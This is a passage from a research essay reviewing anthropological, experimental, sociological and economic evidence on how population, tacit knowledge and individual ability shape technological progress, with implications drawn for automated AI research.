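Collard found the opposite among farmers and herders. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of food-getting tools across 40 groups and 39% of the variation in the number of parts, while risk accounted for no additional variation.

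### The dispute of 2016

Collard also co-authored Vaesen and colleagues' critique, which combined these results into a general argument against the population explanation. They found eight studies that had tested population size against at least one rival explanation. Two of these, Kline and Boyd's study and the one on food producers, supported population size. Four of the other six favoured environmental risk alone.

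Henrich and colleagues thought this count was badly misleading. Three of the six negative studies used the same or very similar data, and another, they said, contained no test. Their main objection was that the negative studies had measured the size of each group rather than the number of people who shared know-how. Most of the hunter-gatherer groups were small parts of much larger networks. The Yurok, Karok and Hupa of northern California, for example, used the same shell money, but Collard had treated them as separate. Henrich and colleagues compared this to counting the kinds of tools in American cities and concluding from the lack of a pattern that population doesn't matter.

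The population figures were also doubtful. The source used by most of the studies that found no effect agreed with an independent review of the census evidence for only one of 15 Californian groups. It gave the North Foothills Yokuts 360 people, compared with 3,900 in the review. Errors of this size could easily hide a real effect.

This is a strong reason to disregard the negative results, but no data could refute the theory if a small group with few tools counts as isolated and a small group with many tools counts as well connected. To test it, researchers need to measure contact before they look at the tools, and such measurements hardly exist for past hunter-gatherers. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* (2023) still describes the evidence as conflicting, with signs that population size predicts the number of tools better among food producers than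 among hunter-gatherers. The paper simulates groups in contact with one another. A small group that can borrow from a large neighbour may own as many tools as the neighbour does, which would hide a real effect of population size.

The two sides also disagreed about what happens when skill declines. Vaesen and colleagues imagined an epidemic that cuts a village's catch with nets from 100 fish a day to 90. With fewer mouths to feed, the villagers could carry on as before or practise more, so Vaesen and colleagues saw no reason to expect them to abandon nets. Henrich and colleagues answered that many tools fail all at once. If a hunter forgets how to make bowstrings, his bow is useless, and so is his knowledge of how to shape arrows. Both sides can be right about different tools, and losses should be most sudden in technologies that stop working when one part is missing.

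Vaesen and colleagues argued more successfully against Powell's claim that population density explains the spread of art and finer tools. Newer genetic estimates suggest that the local population was shrinking when such objects appeared in Africa and was at a historic low when they appeared in Europe.

They also objected that larger societies have full-time smiths and carpenters, who get more practice than anyone in a small band, so a large society could have better tools even if the number of people to learn from made no difference. Neither of the two supporting studies allowed for this. Henrich and colleagues agreed that specialisation matters but argued that it results from accumulated know-how, because people divide up skills once there are too many for one person to learn.

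Both sides of this dispute attribute differences in technology to circumstances such as population, contact, risk and specialisation, and for the question of what limits progress, that agreement matters more than which side is right. Neither side thinks that people with 24 tools were less able than people with hundreds. The record is good evidence that equally able people can end up with very different technologies. However, it contains no population that was much more able than its neighbours and started with the same stock of know-how, so we cannot learn from it how far extra ability would have carried such a population.

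## Laboratory experiments with groups of people

Island peoples and hunter-gatherers differ in climate, food and neighbours as well as in population size. In a laboratory, psychologists can give everyone the same task and starting information, and change only how many people each person learns from. Most of their experiments use transmission chains, in which a participant looks at what one or more earlier participants made, spends a few minutes on the same task, and leaves the result for the next person. Each round of newcomers counts as a generation.

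### Where more people helped

Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had 366 male students play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. After watching a demonstration, the students spent 15 rounds drawing arrowheads, which were easy, and fishing nets, which were hard (*Bigger groups make better tools*, Science News Explores). Between rounds, students could see how well the others had scored and study one person's design. Only the groups of 8 and 16 ended up with better arrowheads than the one demonstrated, and only they kept their nets up to the demonstrated standard.

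Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. The argument was about how many groups had stopped making nets altogether. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, estimated that a person playing alone would have an 80% chance of drawing an arrowhead in the last round. If each group member independently has that chance, the probability that nobody draws a net is 64% for two people but less than 3% for 16. The actual numbers of groups without nets fitted this calculation.

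Derex pointed out that, under Henrich's theory, numbers alone should have this effect. That is a fair defence, but it makes the finding about nets rather modest. Large groups kept the harder skill mainly because at least one member still practised it, and their members were not clearly more likely to make nets than members of small groups.

*Sociality influences cultural complexity* (Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues, 2014) compared people who learned from one predecessor with people who learned from five. In the first experiment, beginners tried to recreate a complicated image with editing software, then wrote instructions for the next generation. Over ten generations, those with five predecessors became steadily better, while those with one did not improve. In the second experiment, the researchers trained the first generation to be experts at tying difficult knots. Later generations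 lost some of the skill, and those with only one predecessor lost it faster.

Kempe and Mesoudi (2014), in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, gave 80 students a 100-piece jigsaw without the picture. Everyone had 12 minutes and started from scratch, but could look at either one or three unfinished jigsaws from the previous generation. Over four generations, the average number of connected pieces rose in the chains where people saw three jigsaws and stayed flat in the chains where they saw one. The evidence is fairly thin, with only five chains of each kind. One person working on the jigsaw for 48 minutes would probably have beaten every chain, since newcomers couldn't keep the pieces that earlier people had put together. The experiment tests whether groups can overcome the losses that come from replacing people, not whether they can outperform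 one person who keeps working.

### Paper planes

By contrast, *Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory* (Caldwell and Millen, 2010) found no benefit from having more people to learn from when building paper planes. The experiment arranged 300 people in 30 chains of ten. Each person spent five minutes watching one, two or three others build planes, then five minutes building one, and earned ten pence for every metre it flew. Planes improved over the generations when people had one or two others to watch. With three, any improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The differences between the three kinds of chain could also have been chance, so the experiment did not establish that having more people to watch was harmful.

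Caldwell and Millen suspected that the timetable caused this result. In the chains where participants could watch three people, one person left and another arrived every 100 seconds, so a plane could disappear before an observer had understood its design.

Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) removed this problem in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* by giving people 90 seconds with each plane. They tested 543 students over eight rounds. Some worked alone throughout, studying their own previous plane each time.

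| Planes each person studied | Participants | Chains | Change in average flight distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own last plane | 31 | 31 | +1.38 m |
| One predecessor's | 128 | 16 | +1.21 m |
| Two predecessors' | 128 | 8 | +0.22 m |
| Four predecessors' | 256 | 8 | −0.23 m |

The larger groups had better planes to copy, because the best of four first attempts usually flies further than a single attempt. People in every condition copied good planes more closely than bad ones, but the more planes they had seen, the less their own planes resembled the earlier ones. Fay and colleagues took this as a sign that four planes were too much for working memory, which holds only about four pieces of information at once.

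A simpler explanation for the lower resemblance is that the 1,449 comparisons by Fay and colleagues pair each new plane with every plane its maker had seen. Someone who copied one of four planes perfectly would still count as a poor copier of the other three. The lack of improvement in the larger groups is well supported, but the evidence that memory caused it is weaker.

### Why the results differ

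One difference between the experiments is whether learners could ignore bad examples. In the arrowhead game, students saw everyone's scores and then chose one design to study. In the image and knot tasks, learners could concentrate on the best of their five predecessors. The students in the experiment by Fay and colleagues had to look at every plane, good or bad.

Kempe and Mesoudi also point to the nature of the task. Additional people help more when their discoveries are compatible. Correct sections of a jigsaw fit together no matter who assembled them, but a good fold from one paper plane can ruin another. Querbes and colleagues raised the same problem of interacting parts about Henrich's model.

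*Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2022), a much larger experiment, found that complex algorithms (step-by-step procedures) survived when newcomers could choose whom to learn from. Its 3,450 participants, in 20 populations of 12 generations each, had to put a hidden sequence of numbers in order. A few of them discovered sorting algorithms that computer scientists already knew. When newcomers could not choose their teachers, the complex algorithms often died out, and people settled for worse procedures that were easier to pass on.

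This supports Vaesen's argument that having many people helps only if learners can find the best performers. The experiment is closer to AI research than the others because algorithms are among the things AI researchers produce. A field with many researchers could still lose a rare good idea if newcomers couldn't tell that it was good, or if it was too hard to explain.

How much people benefit from a group's knowledge also depends partly on their individual abilities, as the memory explanation for the paper planes would imply. In *Children's use of social information from multiple models*, Wilks, Atkinson and Caldwell (2022) had children aged five to ten watch two people search a grid of nine squares for rewards. Each person found some rewards and opened some empty squares, so a child who combined the two searches could do better than either person. The youngest children could not take full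 advantage of both searches when they had to remember them or transfer what they had seen to another grid.

Finally, some skills are hard to learn from a finished product. In an earlier experiment by Caldwell and Millen, planes improved even when people saw only completed planes and their flight distances. Knots are harder to learn this way. *Using Experimental Research Designs to Explore the Scope of Cumulative Culture* describes an experiment by Caldwell, Renner and Atkinson in which some people saw only finished knots, some also had pictures of the steps, and some also had a teacher who could tie the knot. Teachers made a difference for the most complex knots but not for simpler ones. The pictures showed every step but still left out something a teacher could supply, which makes this a very small-scale example of tacit knowledge.

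### Keeping different solutions alive

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, used a game about stopping a virus to test whether too much contact makes people settle on the first good solution. Players mixed three ingredients at a time into a remedy. They began with six ingredients, which allowed 56 mixtures, and two of these mixtures each yielded a new ingredient, A1 or B1. The best mixture containing A1 led to A2, and then to A3 in the same way. B1 likewise led to B2 and B3. To get further, players had to combine A3 with B3, but a player who had already reached A2 would lose points by going back to explore the B track.

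The researchers divided 144 students into 24 groups of six, and each student had 72 attempts. In half of the groups, everyone saw all the other members' remedies after every attempt. Each of the other groups was split into three isolated pairs for the first 36 attempts, after which individual students briefly visited other pairs.

Half of the fully connected groups found A3 and a third found B3, but none found both. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups found both and then combined them. The fully connected groups were ahead at first, but on average they made their best remedy after only 35 attempts and then stopped improving. The other five partly connected groups failed to find both A3 and B3. In three of them, all three pairs happened to follow the same track. In the other two, pairs had followed different tracks, but once they met, they all switched to the one that looked better.

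Derex and Boyd designed the virus game so that players needed both tracks to succeed, and copying was so easy that isolated pairs could not lose a skill. In an earlier experiment, Mason and Watts (2012) found that better-connected groups did better at searching a map for the most rewarding spot. Players could jump from a mediocre spot on that map to any other, whereas in the virus game they had to work through each track in order. Like Henrich and Muthukrishna, Derex and Boyd expect real populations to do best with an intermediate amount of contact.

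The result suggests that sharing every finding immediately could speed up AI research at first but slow it down later. The slowdown would be more serious if major advances often combine approaches that looked inferior when researchers first tried them.

### Does anyone need to understand the technology?

Cassava processing suggests that people can follow an excellent method without knowing why it works. Whether they can also *improve* a method without understanding it is harder to tell from history, so Derex and colleagues (2019) tested this with a wheel that rolled down a one-metre slope. Students tried to make the wheel reach the bottom as quickly as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. *Can technology improve even though people don't understand what they are doing?* (ASU News, 2019) describes one part of the experiment, which had 14 chains of five students. Each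 student had a few tries and passed on some of the results to the next.

Two things determine the wheel's speed. Weights close to the hub make the wheel easier to set spinning, and an unbalanced arrangement can give it a push at the start. The wheels became faster over the five generations, but later students were no better than earlier ones at predicting which of two wheels would roll faster.

In another version, students also passed on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but the wheel did not improve noticeably faster. Most of the theories dealt with only one of the two factors, so they passed on a misunderstanding along with the knowledge. Students who inherited such a theory explored fewer of the alternatives.

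The French psychologist François Osiurak and his colleagues disagree that understanding matters so little. In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021), they repeated part of the wheel experiment and found that students' understanding did improve along with the wheel. The group's earlier study, *Physical intelligence does matter to cumulative technological culture* (2016), used chains of people who made tools. Learners' ability to reason about physical objects predicted the results better than their social abilities did, and their teachers' abilities made only a small difference.

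The 2016 study compares people of different ability who are learning the same task, and suggests that abler learners get more out of the same teaching. However, the people who reasoned well may also have had more experience building things, so the study cannot completely separate the effect of ability from that of know-how.

In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) compared how people and computer programs built virtual totem poles by combining parts. The programs could learn from others but varied their designs only at random. They could not match people's innovation, to which reasoning contributed a lot. Groups of six people built more complex totem poles than any individual could in the same time. But six people make about six times as many attempts in that time, so part of the groups' advantage may come from the extra work.

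Evidence from a real technology is also mixed. *The role of causal knowledge in the evolution of traditional technology* (Harris, Boyd and Wood, 2021) examined what Hadza bow makers in Tanzania know about their bows. The makers understood a good deal about how a bow's design affects its performance, but not everything. The design could therefore have come partly from reasoning and partly from generations of makers keeping whatever worked. A survey of what makers know today cannot show how much each contributed, especially since people may have worked out some of the explanations after the design existed.

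These findings are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of this kind of research, concludes that selectively copying successful solutions is enough for improvement. But understanding a device may still make improvement much faster. Someone who knows roughly why a wheel speeds up will waste fewer attempts than someone who moves the weights at random. In *Beyond social learning*, Singh and Derex argue that the emphasis on social learning has distracted researchers from the other mechanisms of cultural evolution. This is a significant concession from Derex, whose wheel experiment is a standard argument for the importance of social learning.

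The time and money each attempt takes also matter. Trial and error works well enough with a wheel that takes seconds to test. If each attempt took three months and cost millions of dollars, as a large AI training run can, choosing the right attempt would be far more important.

### From minutes to years

The virus game took just over half an hour, and the planes and jigsaws took each person a few minutes per attempt. Such short tasks leave out most of what makes know-how slow to accumulate. The participants needed hardly any specialist knowledge, whereas a researcher may need years of training before contributing anything new. They also learned almost immediately how well they had done. Such experiments will tend to underestimate both the value of experience and the delay caused by waiting for results.

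The products were also simple enough for one person to make. In the experiment by Fay and colleagues, individuals who built eight planes in a row improved about as much as chains of eight different people. The lone students had more practice than anyone in a chain, so the comparison isn't fair, but it does show that the chains accumulated little knowledge, hardly enough to count as cumulative culture.

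The groups were also tiny. Henrich's formula concerns populations of hundreds or thousands, with gains that grow only logarithmically with population size, and nobody can reliably measure that curve by comparing one teacher with five. The experiments do give good reason to think that a larger group can preserve more skills, that learners need some way to identify good work, and that too much copying can eliminate useful alternatives. But we cannot use them to estimate how much faster a field would progress with ten times as many researchers.

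For the same reason, these experiments do not settle whether ability or know-how limits AI research. Most of them varied the number of teachers and left the participants' ability to chance. A more direct test would give more able and less able groups the same difficult problem, provide half of the groups at each level with detailed notes from earlier attempts, and let all the groups work for months. If less able groups with notes overtook more able groups without them, accumulated know-how would matter more than the difference in ability, at least for that problem and that range of people.

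## Case studies of tacit knowledge in science and engineering

In the knot-tying experiment, a teacher passed on something that pictures of every step did not show. Sociologists have found the same thing in laboratories and weapons plants. The learners there already had years of training, but missing know-how could still delay them by months or cost them millions of dollars.

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher who argued that we know more than we can tell. Cyclists, for example, keep their balance by steering into a fall. Polanyi worked out that, for a given tilt, the sharpness of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride.

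### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The British sociologist Harry Collins, who has studied physicists since the early 1970s, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could say but haven't, perhaps because they want to keep it secret or don't realise that anyone needs to hear it. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001) describes experts who don't realise what a visitor needs to know, and visitors who don't know what to ask. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill that comes from practice, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge is knowledge of a community's conventions. Cyclists need it to ride in traffic, because they have to know what drivers in that city expect of one another.

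A machine could acquire a lot of relational knowledge from fuller records. An AI system that read all of a laboratory's logs and messages would find many things that nobody had thought to tell a visitor, though not the things nobody had recorded. Somatic knowledge is less of an obstacle than it seems, because a machine doesn't have to learn the way a human body does. Engineers can program a robot to balance, or let it practise. AI research also requires little manual skill.

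Collins thought collective knowledge would be the hardest kind for machines to acquire. In a review of his 2010 book on the subject, Taber explains that Collins locates this knowledge in society as a whole, with individuals living off it like parasites. In 2001, Collins gave speaking one's native language as an example of an ability people can pass on only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Language models now write fluently after training on text, so written records can evidently convey conventions that nobody has spelled out as rules. But a small research group's conventions may never appear in public text, and in that case a model would have to work with the group or read its messages to learn them.

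### A laser that nobody could build from the papers

Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. It was fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at the seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and at the five North American laboratories that had helped them.

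Several laboratories tried to build the laser using only written sources, including internal reports, and none succeeded. The laboratories that did succeed had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one. Collins later added that nobody had learned to build the laser from a go-between who had never built one.

In *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* (Physics Today), Collins gives an example of what the papers left out. The circuit diagram showed a large capacitor connected to the laser's top electrode. The capacitor was heavy, so scientists working from the diagram naturally put it on the bench. This made the wire to the electrode too long, so its inductance (opposition to sudden changes in current) was too high and the laser would not work. Scientists who had visited a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the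 electrode.

Visits often failed too, because the laboratories with working lasers didn't fully understand them. One scientist had four theories of how the laser worked, all contradicting each other. In another case, a laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found this impossible and didn't know that the precision was unnecessary. A second laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape and a third had used aluminium banister rail, and both of their lasers worked. Collins estimated that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

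Some of the missing knowledge would have been easy to put into words. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always proves you have done something but never gives enough detail for others to do it. British universities were competing with one another, so their scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered little. One said he told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A later article was far more helpful, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that set out to follow it still telephoned the authors first, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from a different material.

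Collins did not claim that contact was strictly necessary. He thought a laboratory could reinvent the laser without reading about it, and noted that a British and a French laboratory had been at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version.

### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

The quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly a vibrating object loses energy. Builders of gravitational-wave detectors want mirrors with a very high Q. For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire crystals at room temperature. Groups at several Western universities tried to repeat the measurement but never got above about 50 million, and some physicists began to doubt the Russian results.

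Collins followed a group at Glasgow University that solved the problem. In the summer of 1998, its members spent a week in Moscow, and then a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, worked in Glasgow for a week, still without success. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 different ways of suspending it before Checkhov discovered from his notebooks that the crystal was not as good as he had said. In June 1999, after another week together, they measured a Q of over 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with an American crystal and no Russians present, which ruled out the suspicion that the Russians just had special crystals.

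The hard part is to hang the crystal from a thread without losing energy through the thread. The Glasgow physicists had been using steel piano wire, while Checkhov used fine silk. He also used a much shorter thread and halved the time spent pumping air out of the chamber for trial runs, so he could make more attempts in a day. The Russians had published some of their tricks, and their book recommended pork fat where the thread touches the crystal, but the exact amount can't be put into words. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose. The Glasgow physicists preferred to run it behind their ears, and found that only some of them had suitable skin.

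The most useful thing they learned was patience. They had been accepting a value once a morning's runs agreed, whereas Checkhov would make tiny changes for days before he believed one. This was easier to learn from someone they trusted. Collins points out that people who thought cycling took one minute to learn would soon conclude that nobody could ride a bicycle. He suggested that scientists publish how many times they failed before their first success and how many attempts a success still takes, which would put some of this tacit knowledge on paper.

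The Russian result was much less difficult to repeat than the 20-year delay suggests. Collins attributes only part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge, since the Cold War had kept the two sides apart and Western laboratories had not worked on the problem continuously. In July 1999, an Australian group briefly reported that it had repeated the result independently. Checkhov's visits therefore saved Glasgow time but were not the only way to get the result.

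### Could people forget how to make nuclear weapons?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would be partly "uninvented". The physics would remain in the textbooks, but anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to reinvent much of the craft.

A chapter of *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) describes how badly the founders of Los Alamos, the American wartime laboratory, underestimated the engineering needed to build an atomic bomb. The first plan called for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries, but less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff.

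The Soviet and British bomb programmes took no less time than the American one, even though they could start from the American design. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, note that a spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945. Soviet physicists, with Stalin's full support, then needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several British scientists had worked on it. The Soviet Union also had to build an industry to produce the materials in a country ruined by war, so missing know-how doesn't explain all of the time it took.

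MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that their computer programs could not replace human judgement, and that the United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers. These claims may well be right, but the designers had an interest in making them.

MacKenzie acknowledges limits to the argument. People starting a new programme would know that the task was possible and roughly how hard it was. Some relevant skills would survive in civilian nuclear power and other military work. A cruder weapon might also require less know-how.

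The Nth Country Experiment, which began in 1964, tested how far newcomers could get without help from experts. The American weapons laboratory at Livermore hired three young physicists to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the laboratory picked them because they knew nothing about the subject. The National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the project, reports that they produced a "credible" design in three years.

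The experiment is good evidence that able people can reconstruct a great deal from codified knowledge, even in a field that governments try to keep secret. However, the physicists only had to produce a design on paper, and Los Alamos had underestimated the work of manufacturing. The experiment is therefore compatible with the Soviet case. AI research has a similar division between knowing the design of a published model and getting a long training run to finish.

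### Relearning to make Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. The government ended production and closed the plant after the Cold War, but then needed more for a refurbishment programme that began in 2000. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the responsible agency lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make the material. Problems with Fogbank cost $69 million and delayed the programme by at least a year.

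GAO blamed poor records and the departure of almost everyone who had made the material. The agency's reply, reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), denied ever losing the recipe. It said that starting a complicated plant from scratch is always difficult, but admitted that the retirements had made this harder. The Center argued that GAO's findings show mismanagement rather than a lack of expertise, and much in GAO's report supports this view. The new plant opened about a year late, partly because of an unrealistic schedule and a dispute over safety rules, and the agency did not use its small pilot plant for practice as planned.

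But people also lacked knowledge that a complete recipe would not have supplied. The new process purified the material better than the old one had, which made the final product worse because a later step had always depended on an impurity. Nobody had documented or tested this dependence. Once the engineers understood the problem, they began adding the impurity. The original experts could perhaps have got the old process running again, but they could not have told their successors why it worked. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, which discusses Los Alamos's account of the recovery, concludes that the agency only needed to give the work enough attention.

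Good records can help. By its own account, Los Alamos National Laboratory still uses the production records of Rocky Flats, another closed weapons plant, whose staff documented every process in detail. The laboratory does not say how much its engineers still had to work out for themselves.

### Why chip factories copy everything

Chip manufacturing is more like AI development than any of these cases is. A few rich companies compete, and each attempt is slow and expensive. The work involves hundreds of steps that affect one another, and engineers judge a change mainly by measuring the results.

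When Intel opens a new factory, it follows a policy called Copy Exactly. The new factory uses the same machines, settings and procedures as the one where engineers developed the process, and its staff can't make even sensible changes on their own. The policy makes sense because, as the Fogbank impurity shows, nobody knows everything that a working process depends on. A different pipe or supplier might reduce the yield (the share of chips that work), and finding the cause could take months. By copying even the details that seem irrelevant, a company can transfer know-how that its engineers aren't aware of.

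Exact copying is much easier with software, since a company can duplicate an AI model or a training program perfectly in minutes. But copying only reproduces what already works. To develop the next generation of chips, or to run training on new hardware, engineers have to change things and find out what breaks.

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the supply of these chips limits how fast AI companies can grow. TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in 2020. In 2023, it postponed the start of production from 2024 to 2025 because it couldn't find enough workers who knew how to install the equipment, and it sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. The Verge's *Inside TSMC's very secretive chip training facility* describes how TSMC trains engineers to "seed" its new factories in the United States, Japan and Germany. In late 2024, Fortune reported that yields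 in Arizona had surpassed those in Taiwan.

TSMC was therefore able to transfer its know-how from Taiwan to Arizona within a few years. It had advantages that a competitor would lack, including full access to a working process and experienced staff it could send to the new site. The Arizona case is good evidence that an organisation can copy its own abilities, but weak evidence of how quickly an outsider could catch up.

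One view is that TSMC's ability lies in its whole workforce, because each engineer knows how to keep a small part of the process running and nobody could run all of it. If so, a competitor would gain little by hiring a few stars. TSMC's reliance on large numbers of trained people fits this view but doesn't establish it, because any large factory needs thousands of workers, wherever its know-how is. Some of the know-how is also recorded, and TSMC says that in 2026 it launched a generative-AI system to help manage its trade secrets. If a single AI system could learn what all the engineers know, the division of knowledge among them would no longer matter much.

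### How much the missing knowledge mattered

The cases differ a lot in what people had to start with and in how they obtained the rest.

| Case | Starting point | Source of the missing know-how | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEA laser in Britain | Articles and internal reports | Visits, calls, new staff, trial and error | Some succeeded within 18 months of the announcement |
| Sapphire in Glasgow | Papers and a book | Three weeks of work with the Russians | About a year from the first visit |
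| Soviet atomic bomb | A spy's detailed description | Mostly fresh development | Four years |
| Nth Country design | Unclassified literature | The physicists' own calculations | Three years, on paper only |
| Fogbank | Few records, a pilot plant | Fresh experiments | About a year and a half after production problems began |
| TSMC in Arizona | The company's own process | Trained and transferred staff | More than four years, including construction |

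These delays did not last for generations, unlike the losses in Tasmania. They were still long by the standards of an intelligence explosion, but most of the delay came from things like secrecy between competitors, travel, and building factories, which would not necessarily hold up automated researchers.

Experienced people usually saved time, but new experiments could replace them. Hiring an expert helps most when the expert knows what matters or has habits that learners can copy without understanding them. It would have helped less with the Fogbank impurity, because even the original makers had not understood it and only experiments could explain it.

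The participants were all highly trained, so the cases show little about what greater ability could have achieved. Los Alamos comes closest to a test. It had perhaps the most talented group of physicists ever to work in one place, but when the project required a less familiar branch of physics, their work was at first too formal and mathematical. MacKenzie reports that most of the useful intuitions came from discussions with Geoffrey Taylor, a British physicist with immense experience in that branch. Talent did not make up for the lack of experience, at least not quickly enough for a wartime project, though the group was able enough to use what Taylor told them.

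The way researchers choose their cases is also a problem. Sociologists have little reason to write about a laboratory that follows a published method and succeeds at the first attempt. Collins says he chose experimental physicists partly because the practical side of knowledge is easier to see in their work than in that of theorists. He also studied techniques when they were new. He later pointed out that difficult procedures tend to become routine as scientists understand them better or manufacturers sell the equipment ready-made. By 1974, two or three firms were already selling TEA lasers.

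Selection can also hide failures. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work and gave up. Collins happened to hear about it, but most such attempts probably go unrecorded. Finding out how often tacit knowledge holds up research would require giving a random sample of published methods to competent strangers and recording how many succeed from the text alone and how long the others take.

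## Statistical studies of inventors and scientists

Economists and psychologists can avoid hand-picking cases by linking patents and publications to the school, tax and military records of many thousands of people. These records also cover people with a wide range of ability, whereas nearly everyone in the case studies was highly trained.

### Measured ability and later inventions

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed several thousand talented American children since the 1970s. Most had taken the SAT by age 13. Because the test is meant for students finishing high school, it was hard enough to separate the able from the extremely able. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) compared more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1% for ability, more than 25 years after they were tested. The highest-scoring quarter were much more likely than the lowest-scoring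 quarter to have earned a doctorate, published research or obtained a patent. This contradicts the popular idea that extra ability stops mattering above a certain level. Among 320 participants in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning, 15% held a patent, compared with about 1% of the general population. In a similar group of 259 recruited by Duke University, 9% did.

Park, Lubinski and Benbow's *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (2008) tested whether high scorers did better only because they got into longer or better courses. It compared participants who had the same level of degree, using a sample of 1,586. At each level (bachelor's, master's and doctorate), those with higher maths scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication.

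Other differences between the children could explain part of this. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) reports that participants who had more opportunities to study science before university went on to publish and patent more, even after some adjustment for their maths ability. A related study of outstanding science students found that those who became leaders in their fields worked longer hours. Wai and Brown also regard the abilities as partly a product of education.

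An analysis of many studies found a correlation of only 0.19 between cognitive test scores and scientific achievement, so scores accounted for about 4% of the variation. The analysis excluded gifted children and relied largely on self-reported achievements. A weak correlation is also compatible with large differences in patenting rates between high and low scorers, because so few people patent anything.

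Very able people are so rare that they make up only a small share of patent holders. At American patenting rates, a population of a million would have 10,000 patent holders. About 100 people would be in the top 1 in 10,000 for ability, and 15 of them would hold patents. Those 15 might still produce a large share of the most important inventions, which a count of patent holders can't show.

Finland has better data on family background. *Parental Education and Invention* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2023) linked 1.45 million people to their parents and to European patent records, which identified 9,844 of them as inventors. The data also include many of the men's scores on an intelligence test that the army gives conscripts at about 20. *The Social Origins of Inventors* (2017), an earlier paper by the same economists, found that men with higher scores were more likely to become inventors,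 even compared with brothers close to them in age. Brothers usually share parents, a home and a neighbourhood, so this comparison is probably the best evidence that ability itself matters. It isn't conclusive, because one brother may have had a better teacher or more interest in machines.

In the Finnish records, children of the richest parents were about ten times as likely to become inventors as children of the poorest. Most of this difference disappeared when the economists took parents' education into account. To check whether education was the cause, they used the distance from each parent's birthplace to the nearest university. People who grew up near a university are more likely to get a degree, but living near one does not change the genes they pass on. The economists concluded that a parent's university education greatly raises a child's chance of inventing. University might also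 affect whom people marry, so the method does not entirely rule out genes. The effect of parents' education became much weaker after Finland introduced comprehensive schools in the early 1970s, which suggests that schools began to provide some of what only educated parents had provided before.

### Learning what to invent

In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, the economists Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues (2019) linked 1.2 million inventors to tax records and, for some, to school test scores from New York City. Children who did well in maths at about age eight were much more likely to become inventors, but mainly if their parents were well off. Poor children in the top 5% for maths were no more likely to invent than affluent children with below-average scores.

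Bell and colleagues attribute much of the gap to exposure, meaning contact with inventors during childhood. Children whose families moved to an area with many inventors were more likely to become inventors, especially if they moved when young. Inventors also tended to patent in the technologies common where they grew up. Among people living in Boston, those who grew up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, while those who grew up in Minneapolis, which has many medical device makers, were especially likely to patent medical devices. Girls were more likely to go on to invent in a field if women in their area did so, but the number of local men inventing in that field made no difference.

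In *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, Henrich told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people whose same-sex parent holds patents in a field are nine times as likely to patent in that field. This claim combines separate findings from a study by Bell and colleagues. The ninefold figure compares the children of inventors with all other children and counts patents in any field. The study also found that children tend to invent in exactly the same narrow field as their parents. The ratio for a single field could be much higher than nine, because very few other people patent in it.

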